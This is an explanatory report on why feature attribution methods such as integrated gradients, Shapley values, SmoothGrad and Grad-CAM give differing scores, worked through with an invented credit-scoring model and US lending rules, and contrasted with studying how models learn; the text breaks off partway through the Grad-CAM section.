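# Integrated gradients and other attribution methods: why they disagree, and why explaining a decision differs from explaining how a model learned

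## Two questions about a model: why this output, and how it was learned

A feature attribution assigns each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The features might be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, reports that dozens have appeared over the past decade. Integrated gradients, introduced in 2017, is one of the best known. Two methods applied to the same output of the same model often produce different scores, and many researchers study why this happens and which scores to trust.

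Attribution methods take a finished model as given. Other researchers study training to find out how the model came to decide as it does. This question is open because developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes down the rule the model learns.

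A lender's model that refuses an applicant will do to introduce the terms.

### A model and its two gradients

A model is a function, f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers, here the applicant's credit record. The weights θ are numbers learned in training, and they are the same for every applicant. The output is a single number, the score. A model that sorts images into many classes produces one score per class, and an attribution explains one score at a time.

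Suppose the lender's score is the log odds of default: the natural logarithm of the probability that the applicant fails to repay, divided by the probability that they repay. The lender refuses anyone who scores above −1, which corresponds to a default probability of about 27 per cent. An invented model with four weights could look like this:

f(x; θ) = 2 × (share of credit limit in use) + 0.8 × (late payments in the past year) + 0.1 × (default rate in the applicant's postcode, in per cent) − 4

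An applicant uses 90 per cent of their credit limit, has one late payment and lives in a postcode where 12 per cent of borrowers default. Their score is 1.8 + 0.8 + 1.2 − 4 = −0.2, which corresponds to a default probability of about 45 per cent, so the lender refuses the application.

A gradient is a list of slopes, and f has two kinds. The gradient with respect to x measures how fast the score rises as each feature of the record rises, with the weights fixed. Here it is 2, 0.8 and 0.1. The gradient with respect to θ measures how fast the score rises as each weight rises, with the applicant's features fixed. Here it is 0.9, 1, 12 and 1, so raising the postcode weight from 0.10 to 0.11 would raise this applicant's score by 0.12. In a neural network, backpropagation computes both by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output, layer by layer. Many attribution methods use the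 gradient with respect to x, while training uses the gradient with respect to θ.

In the invented model, the slopes with respect to x are the same for every applicant. A neural network is nonlinear, so its slopes can differ greatly from one applicant to another. Some credit models are large collections of decision trees, where θ stands for the trees' split points and the values at their leaves. The score of such a model changes only in jumps and has zero slope between them, so attribution methods for trees have to work without gradients.

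### Training as a path through the weights

Training needs a measure of error, the loss, written L. For a past loan a common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so that a confident wrong prediction costs a lot. Training begins with some initial weights θ0, takes a small batch of past loans, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction:

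new θ = old θ − η × (gradient of L with respect to θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Repeating the step T times gives a sequence of weights θ0, θ1, ..., θT, and the finished model uses the last set, θT.

A single training step shows how a model can acquire a weight on postcode. Suppose every weight starts at zero, so that the model gives everyone a default probability of one half, and the first batch holds two old loans. The first borrower had the same record as the applicant above and defaulted. The second came from a postcode with a 4 per cent default rate and repaid. With this loss, each loan changes each weight by η × (outcome − predicted probability) × (value of the feature), where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. If η is 0.01, the first loan raises the postcode weight by 0.01 × 0.5 × 12 = 0.06 and the second lowers it by 0.01 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.02,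 leaving it at 0.04. If both borrowers had lived in the same postcode, the two changes would have cancelled out.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. The research group EleutherAI released its Pythia language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, and other researchers use these checkpoints to study how a model changes. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), for example, compared models with 14 million to 410 million weights at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 128,000. This spacing shows the first few hundred steps in more detail than the rest.

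A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In a neural network, it typically fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds therefore follow different paths and end at different θT, even when the finished models are about equally accurate. Measuring the seed's effect requires retraining the model, which is expensive for large models. *Pythia* (2023) covers one run per model because 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million US dollars in computing. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

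### Explaining one refusal

A local explanation accounts for a model's output on one input, such as one applicant's score, rather than its behavior across all applicants. Feature attribution is the most common kind. To say that a feature contributed to the score, we have to compare its value with an alternative, and there are many possible alternatives. The reference input used for this comparison is called the baseline, written x′. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices: a record of all zeros, the population average, a record drawn from the training data, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image.

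In the invented credit model, each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's value. The table below shows these contributions for two baselines, the average of all applicants and the average of those who only just passed.

| Feature | Applicant | All applicants | Contribution | Just passed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit in use | 90% | 40% | 1.00 | 80% | 0.20 |
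| Late payments | 1 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Postcode default rate | 12% | 8% | 0.40 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Gap in score | | | 2.12 | | 1.12 |

The main reason for the refusal is heavy use of credit when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but it is the late payment when the comparison is with those who just passed, because people near the cutoff also tend to use most of their credit. Both columns are correct, and each fully explains the gap between this applicant and a different comparison group.

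Lenders in the United States face this choice. Under Regulation B, the federal rule on equal access to credit, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific reasons or tell them they have the right to ask for them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a scoring system may pick as its reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, or below the average of all applicants. For a scorecard that adds up points, these are the two calculations in the table.

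How often the choice of baseline changes an explanation depends on the model and the population. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured this on simulated credit files. They explained each refusal first against a broad sample of applicants just inside the cutoff, and then against the applicants in that band whose records most resembled the refused applicant's. Changing the baseline in this way changed the leading reason in 32 per cent of refusals. When they kept the first baseline and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation, the leading reason changed only 7 per cent of the time. In that setting, the baseline mattered more than the model's errors. Because the files are simulated, the 32 per cent figure does not estimate the rate for any real lender.

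When features interact, the baseline can also determine whether a feature gets any credit. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies its two features, f = x₁ × x₂, at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the straight line from baseline to input. It assigns ½ to each feature when the baseline is (0, 0), but 0 to the first and 1 to the second when the baseline is (1, 0), because only the second feature then differs between baseline and input.

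An attribution should be checked for two properties. The first is faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model does, as opposed to how plausible it looks. An applicant told "too much of your credit limit in use" will probably find that believable, and so will the loan officer, even if the main reason for the refusal was the postcode. The CFPB requires faithfulness. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its bearing on creditworthiness is unclear. Anyone can check the faithfulness of an explanation for a model with four weights by reading the formula, but nobody can do this for a model with millions, so researchers have had to invent indirect tests.

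Faithfulness concerns the model, not the world. A large score for late payments means that the model's output depends on them, relative to the baseline, but not that late payments cause default. Barez and colleagues also point out that attribution in general identifies which inputs matter without showing how the model processes them.

The other property is stability. An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input, the random sampling or the training seed changes in ways that should not matter. Sarpong and Commey include one strict version among their axioms, which requires a constant K such that the attributions for two inputs a distance d apart are never more than K × d apart. This version covers small changes to the input but not changes to the seed.

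In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) tested how much the random seed used in training affects feature rankings. Using the records of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, they trained 100 tree-based models that differed only in their seeds. They then ranked 79 input columns in each model by SHAP, an attribution method that comes from game theory. All the models had an accuracy of around 79.5 per cent. Credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, but the models agreed much less about the middle of the ranking. A column recording whether the customer carried a revolving balance in August 2005 took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Overall agreement between the rankings was still 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that a single summary figure can hide large differences in the middle ranks. Lin and Wang ranked features by their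 total effect over many accounts, so the result does not show how often one person's stated reasons would change with the seed. It does give lenders grounds for caution about any reason outside the top few.

### Two questions about the same model

Suppose the lender looks at the table and worries about the last feature, postcode. In the United States, postcodes (ZIP codes) are a strong proxy for race, as *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes in discussing a hypothetical lender whose model weights them heavily. The lender can ask two questions.

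"Why did the model refuse this applicant?" is a question about f(x; θT) with the weights held fixed. We answer it by varying x, either comparing the applicant with a baseline or changing a feature to see how the score changes. θT and a few records for comparison are enough to do this, so we don't need to know how the model was trained.

"Why did the model come to rely on postcode?" is a question about the path from θ0 to θT and the data that drove each step. It can be answered without reference to any particular applicant. In the hypothetical case, the lender builds the model from its own data to avoid paying for credit reports. The missing reports might explain the reliance on postcode, because a model trained without them can lower its loss only through the columns it has, including postcode. To check, the lender could retrain the model with the reports included, or go through the checkpoints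 to see when the postcode weight grew and on which loans.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the same two questions, "why did a model do X on Y input" and "why did the model develop this behavior?" They grant that the first is useful to companies, for compliance among other things, but argue that a science of AI has to address the second. US credit law requires lenders to answer only a modest version of the first. Under the CFPB's interpretation, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, let alone how the factor came to be in the model.

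The first half of this report covers why a model produced a particular output, using integrated gradients and its main alternatives. The second half covers how the model learned to produce it and the tools for studying training.

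## Integrated gradients

To explain a linear model, people usually multiply each feature's weight by its value. A neural network has no fixed weight per feature, so early attribution methods took the slope at the input and multiplied that by the feature's value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed with a one-feature function how this can fail:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

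ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output of f therefore rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must account for the whole rise because it is the only feature. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so slope times value gives x a score of 0.

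This problem, called saturation, is common in practice. If a classifier is almost certain that a picture shows a fireboat, slightly changing any one pixel hardly affects the output, so the slopes at that picture are of little use for identifying which pixels led to the classification.

### The formula and why the scores add up

Integrated gradients uses the slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. Start at the baseline x′ and move every feature towards its value in the input x at a constant rate. At a fraction α of the way, the features have the values x′ + α(x − x′). The score of feature i is its average slope along this line, multiplied by the distance the feature has moved:

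IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the point at fraction α is 2α. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so it averages ½. The feature moves by 2, so its score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full rise in the output.

With several features, the scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. To see why, write g(α) for the output at fraction α, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). Feature i moves at speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

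g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

We now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which equals f(x) − f(x′). Each term on the right becomes the score of one feature. The same proof works for a curved path if we replace the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ with each feature's rate of change at α. This version is the fundamental theorem for line integrals.

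The proof of completeness uses slopes, and a network built from ReLUs has kinks where slopes do not exist. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that f needs to be more than continuous with slopes almost everywhere, which Sundararajan and colleagues had assumed was enough. Cantor's staircase, for example, is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose output never changes faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, which covers common networks, as long as the path does not run along a kink. For f = max(x₁, x₂), the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink, so integrated gradients is undefined there, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated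 Gradients Attribution Method*.

Completeness puts the scores in the same unit as the model's output, so users can add up the scores of a group of features. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, the pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46 per cent of the prediction and all other pairs contributed −3 per cent. In a related network, several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores even though their neighbors differed. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms and atom pairs.

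### Computing the scores

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over m equally spaced points, at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, 2, ..., m. With m = 5, the points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With m = 25, it is 0.96.

Each point requires one gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5 per cent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend using completeness as an error check, by comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and increasing m if the two differ noticeably. In the example, the scores add up to 0.8 instead of 1, so five points are too few.

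Scores can pass this check and still be inaccurate, because errors in different features' scores may cancel out. The check also cannot show whether the baseline or the path was a good choice, since exact integration gives the same total along every path between the same two points.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues did not try to show by experiment that their method was better than others. Suppose a test deletes the pixels with the highest scores and the output barely falls. The attribution may be wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, or the damaged image may be unlike anything the model saw in training. They could think of no test that told these causes apart, so they listed properties that any good method should have. Besides completeness, the main ones are:

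- Sensitivity: if the input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output differs too, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, whatever their internal structure.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output scores zero.
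- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, they get equal scores.

Slope times value fails sensitivity, as the opening example shows, but integrated gradients has all five properties. It satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the slopes of f, which depend on the function and not on how a network computes it. Two networks that learn the same function in different training runs therefore get identical scores.

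### How the path changes the scores

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but any other path between them also yields scores. Sundararajan and colleagues call this family path methods. The choice of path can change the scores when features interact. Take again f = x₁ × x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, so the straight line gives each feature ½.

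Suppose the path instead raises x₁ first and then x₂. While x₁ rises, x₂ is still 0, so the output doesn't change and x₁ scores 0. While x₂ rises, x₁ is already 1, so x₂ is credited with the whole increase, and the scores are (0, 1). Reversing the order gives (1, 0). Lerma and Lucas draw the path as a curve between opposite corners of a square. The area under the curve is x₁'s score and the area above it is x₂'s, so bending the curve shifts credit from one feature to the other while the total stays at 1.

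The choice of path doesn't affect the scores when features don't interact. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) prove in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score is the change in its own function between the baseline and the input. The four-weight credit model is such a sum, so all path methods that use the same baseline give the same scores for the refusal.

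Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the attributions from all the paths that change one feature at a time. For x₁ × x₂ this again gives ½ each, but the two methods disagree on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Since x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line, integrated gradients assigns it the full change of 1 and assigns x₂ nothing. Shapley values give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

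Ward and colleagues, who work at the credit software company Zest AI, defend the straight line on practical grounds. Changing one feature at a time produces mixed records, such as one with the refused applicant's late payments and an average applicant's card use, and some are unlike any record in the training data. The straight line usually stays closer to the data. In their experiments with missing data, Shapley values could be less consistent than scores from the straight line. They used a version of integrated gradients that also handles decision trees. Where the line crosses a split in a tree, this version attributes the jump in the output to the feature tested at that split.

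### Is integrated gradients the only method that satisfies the axioms?

Sundararajan and colleagues used two claims to argue that the axioms single out integrated gradients. The first was that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second was that the straight line gives the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, satisfy all the axioms too. If both claims had been correct, anyone who accepted the axioms and wanted a single path would have had to use integrated gradients.

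Sundararajan and colleagues borrowed the claim about path methods from the economics of cost sharing, where several parties each demand some amount of a service, a function gives the total cost, and a rule divides that cost among them. Integrated gradients corresponds to a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley described in 1974. In 2004, Eric Friedman proved that cost-sharing rules with the relevant properties must be path methods or averages of them. Sundararajan and colleagues treated attribution as the same mathematical problem, with the baseline corresponding to zero demand.

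Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that a difference between cost sharing and attribution invalidates the proof. Higher demand never lowers the total cost, so Friedman could assume non-decreasing cost functions and non-negative shares. But a network's output can fall as a feature increases, and a feature that lowers the output needs a negative score. Once negative scores are possible, the axioms allow methods that Friedman's theorem excludes.

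The product f = x₁ × x₂ can illustrate this. Take a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that overshoots:

(0, 0) → (2, 0) → (2, 1) → (1, 1)

On the first leg, x₂ is 0, so x₁'s score stays at 0. On the second leg, x₁ is 2, so x₂'s score rises to 2. On the third leg, x₁ falls by 1 while x₂ is 1, so x₁'s score drops to −1. The final scores, (−1, 2), add up to 1, and a method that uses such paths satisfies all four axioms. But for positive values this function never falls when a feature rises, so a monotone path, which moves each feature in one direction only, could not give a negative score here. Neither could an average of monotone paths. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, so the 2017 claim is false.

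Lundstrom and colleagues found the same mistake in two later uniqueness claims, one of them in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020). They left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is at least an average over paths.

Lerma and Lucas had already refuted the claim that the symmetry axiom requires a straight path. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, so the path can curve in every other case. They constructed a rule that satisfies the axiom by drawing a straight line when it applies, and that adds a bend when it does not. For baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.5), their path passes through (0.4375, 0.1875), which is off the straight line. With f = x₁ × x₂, the features then score about 0.23 and 0.27, whereas the straight line gives 0.25 each. Lerma and Lucas call their rule artificial and see no reason to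 use it in place of the straight line.

Additional axioms can repair both steps. Lundstrom and colleagues add non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. This rules out the overshooting path. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, the axiom leaves exactly the monotone path methods and their averages. This result holds for smooth models and, with a technical condition, for ReLU networks.

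To get from there to the straight line, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. A change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. All features then share one value at the baseline and another at the input, so the symmetry axiom applies to every pair and the path has to be straight. Changing back to the old units rescales the path but keeps it straight.

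That result covers only methods that use one monotone path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also use stronger axioms to compare integrated gradients with a much wider class of methods, including Shapley values. One of these axioms is proportionality, which requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's score is proportional to its value. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (1, 3), the output is 64. Integrated gradients splits it into 16 and 48, while Shapley values split it into 19 and 45, which violates the axiom. Proportionality is an attractive rule for investors who pool their money, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for model inputs.

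Another of their results concerns products of powers, such as x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients divides the credit in proportion to the exponents, giving x₁ a share of 100/101, while Shapley values give each feature half. Integrated gradients is the only method that splits such products in proportion to the exponents and gives close polynomial approximations of a smooth model nearly the same scores as the model itself.

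These theorems hold, but none of them shows that a user should accept its axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best attribution method exists. Ward and colleagues call uniqueness irrelevant for most applications, because competing uniqueness claims usually depend on slight differences between lists of axioms.

### Choosing a baseline

The axioms don't determine the baseline, but the scores depend directly on it. Because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline always scores zero. The usual baseline for images is black, so black pixels score zero even when the network uses them, for instance to recognize a blackbird. With a white baseline, white pixels score zero instead. In the credit example, if the baseline is a record of all zeros, the late-payments feature scores zero for an applicant who has none, even though their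 clean record makes them a better risk than the average applicant.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself and not just its difference from the baseline's score. They say the baseline should also carry no signal at all. An attacker can imperceptibly change a picture of a microscope so that its "elephant" score drops to zero, but the picture still shows a microscope, and traces of the microscope could appear in the attributions. For text, they use a vector of zeros in place of each word's vector. No actual word has this vector, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

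Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the black image as a baseline. They argue that people and models both process an image through its pixel values, for which zero is the natural starting point. But they also show that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for an entirely black image. The attributions then explain only how the detector's output for the actual input differs from its output for the black image.

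*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a setting the user has to choose, and each choice as an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. Having to choose can be useful because it makes that assumption explicit. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes this point about climate and weather models, but warns that the usual baseline, the average state of the system, may never occur. Even when the baseline and the input are both real states, the straight line between them can pass through physically meaningless ones, where the model's gradients may be unrealistic.

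Sarpong and Commey sort the variants of integrated gradients by whether they change the baseline, the path or both.

### Averaging over several baselines

A simple remedy is to average the scores from a black baseline and a white one. A black pixel still scores zero with the black baseline but can get a nonzero score with the white one. The technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also lists images of random pixels and the image farthest from the input as baselines. With the farthest image, every pixel differs from its baseline value, so none automatically scores zero.

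Expected gradients draws its baselines from the training data, instead of using an artificial black image, and averages the resulting scores. Lundstrom and colleagues show that adapted forms of the axioms hold for such averages. Completeness, for example, becomes the requirement that the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. The method needs more computation, and *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often overrates irrelevant background.

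The user still has to decide which examples to average over, just as the lender had to choose between all applicants and those who barely passed.

### Changing the path

*Attribution in Scale and Space* replaces the straight line with a path of blurred images, from a heavily blurred version of the input to the sharp original. The scores come from the slopes along this path. This method, Blur IG, needs no black or white image. A black pixel surrounded by brighter ones becomes lighter when the image blurs, so its value changes along the path and it can get a score. The user has to choose the maximum blur, which should be strong enough to leave no information in the image. Blurring also requires features that have neighbors, like pixels or moments in a sound recording, unlike the columns of a credit file, which have no such order.

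*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different fault, the speckled scores that integrated gradients often gives to pixels outside the object. In one example, the output barely changed after the first 30 per cent of the straight line, but the slopes for individual pixels stayed large. By completeness, the scores collected over the rest of the line sum to nearly zero across all pixels. The scores for each pixel need not cancel, however, and because the slopes at successive points were correlated, irrelevant pixels accumulated scores.

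Guided IG builds the path step by step to avoid steep slopes. At each step it takes the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, picks the 10% with the smallest slopes, and moves only those towards the input. It repeats this until the image is complete. The scores still satisfy completeness, but the path now depends on the model. Linearity fails in general because the sum of two models may have a different path from either of them.

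Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the resulting maps with objects marked by human annotators, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. With a black baseline and the Inception network, Guided IG raised the score on ordinary photographs from 0.655 to 0.712, but lowered it on 165 retinal scans from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points, called anchors, raised the retinal score to 0.863. Users must therefore also choose the number of anchors, which has a large effect, in addition to the baseline and the share of pixels to move. The black-pixel problem also remains, because a pixel that is already at its final value never moves.

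*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces the speckle with a path that does not depend on the model. Singular value decomposition breaks the difference between image and baseline into simple patterns ordered by strength, and the path adds the strongest first. In natural photographs, the strong patterns tend to be broad shapes and the weak ones fine texture and noise. An overlap setting between 0 and 1 controls how many patterns enter at the same time. At 1 they all enter together, which gives the straight-line path. Kim and colleagues use 0.4.

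This path can also move black pixels. In a two-by-two image with three pixels of value 1 and one black pixel, the strongest pattern alone gives the black pixel a value of about 0.45, and adding the weaker pattern returns it to 0. The path is not monotone, so the method falls outside the class defined by non-decreasing positivity, though completeness still holds. Kim and colleagues prove that their ordering gives the best approximation to the full image at each level of detail, but they state that this does not make the scores more faithful, and that the straight line has no such guarantee either. The user still chooses the baseline and the overlap.

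### Two other proposals from 2026

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) keeps the straight line but averages over baselines placed at random along it. The paper proves that this equals computing integrated gradients once with a weight on each slope. If the baselines are spread evenly, the weight at a fraction α of the way from the original baseline to the input is α, so slopes near the original baseline count for little and slopes near the input count almost fully. The method takes no more computation than ordinary integrated gradients.

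Its main claimed advantage is less noise. If the slopes contain random errors that are independent from point to point, the variance of the scores falls to one third. Kamalov and colleagues confirmed this in 1,000 trials on each of three small functions. But the scores shrink too. For a linear model they are half as large, while the typical size of the noise falls only to about 58 per cent, so the noise is about 15 per cent larger relative to the scores.

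The weighting also brings back part of the problem that integrated gradients was meant to solve. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, all the change happens in the first half of the line, where the weights are low, so the score is 0.25 although the output rises by 1. Completeness no longer holds in its usual form, because the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output along the line. Black pixels still score zero with a black baseline, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ remains. The user has to choose the first baseline and how to spread the others.

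*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the absence of information as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. Starting from the input, the method changes the image in small steps that move the model's prediction towards this reference by the shortest route between the two sets of probabilities. It then adds up the gradients along the image's path. The method doesn't require choosing a black or blurred image as a reference, and any pixel can change. On six image classifiers, it improved most clearly on one measure of quality and was competitive on others.

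The scores add up relative to the image that the method actually reaches, and the model's prediction for that image may not be exactly uniform. An undecided prediction also does not guarantee an empty image, for the same reason that a zero "elephant" score does not. Martino and Tschiatschek limit the size of each step and penalize abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, which adds more settings to choose. They mention that the reference prediction could also be a tie between two classes, so that the scores would explain why the model gave one of those classes a higher probability than the other.

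## Other methods that use gradients or backpropagation

Integrated gradients needs many gradient computations per explanation, while most of the methods below take a single backward pass through the network. Saliency maps, gradient times input and SmoothGrad use the true derivatives of f with respect to the input. Deconvolution, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT also work backwards from the output, but at some layers they replace the derivative with a different rule. Grad-CAM uses true derivatives with respect to an internal layer instead of the input.

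A small network from the appendix of Sundararajan and colleagues makes the methods easy to compare. Network A computes

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

The −1 is a bias, a constant that the network adds regardless of the input. The output is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

### Saliency maps and gradient times input

A saliency map shows how steeply the class score changes with each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned that a network is approximately linear close to any given image, so its slopes there play the role of weights. A color pixel has three slopes, one per color channel c, and the map keeps the largest in absolute value:

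Mᵢ = max over c of |∂f/∂xᵢ,c|

In network A, the slopes at (3, 1) are 1 and −1. The map gives both features a 1, so it doesn't show that x₂ lowers the output.

Gradient times input is the slope-times-value method from the previous section, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Its scores keep their sign, and here they are 3 and −1. They add up to 2 although the output is 1, because the bias contributes −1 and the method doesn't assign that to any feature.

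The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while gradient times input estimates how much each input contributes to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is larger for the second, where an extra dollar adds $10 to the final capital rather than $1.05. Gradient times input is larger for the first, which supplies $105,000 of the final capital, compared with $10,000 from the second.

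### SmoothGrad

Saliency maps of photographs tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed a picture by an amount too small to see and found that the slopes for a single pixel swung sharply, even though the network classified every version correctly. They concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the slope at one point. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

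SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∇f(x + noiseₖ)

The user chooses the amount of noise and the number of copies. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They compared maps by eye for a random sample of 200 images and found theirs more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. They acknowledge, however, that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does.

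Averaging over nearby points does little to fix saturation. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with noise at 20 per cent of a range from 0 to 2, fewer than one noisy copy in 100 lands where the function slopes.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Backpropagation sends a signal R back from the output, and every ReLU on the way either passes it on or stops it. Let z be the number that entered the ReLU when the network computed its output. The three rules are:

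- Gradient: pass R on if z > 0.
- Deconvolution: pass R on if R > 0.
- Guided backpropagation: pass R on if z > 0 and R > 0.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced deconvolution to show which input patterns excite a network's internal units. Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution differs from the gradient only in its rule for ReLUs. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) because they wanted a variant of deconvolution that works on more kinds of network.

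Stopping negative signals removes much of the clutter from a map, but it also removes evidence against the class. In network A, the signal that reaches the ReLU around x₂ is −1, so both methods give x₂ a score of 0 at every input, even though raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0 when x₁ is 3.

Guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps in Smilkov and colleagues' comparison, though it often failed on images with uniform backgrounds. But the sharpness of these maps is a poor guide to how well they explain a decision. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that guided backpropagation's maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical on a photograph of both animals. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) also notes that randomizing the weights of the later layers doesn't change the maps.

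### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted maps that differ between classes. Their method applies to convolutional networks, which turn an image into feature maps. Each feature map is a grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM usually takes the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer and proceeds in two steps. It first averages the slope of the class score over all Z positions (i, j) in each map, which gives the map a weight:

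αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j)

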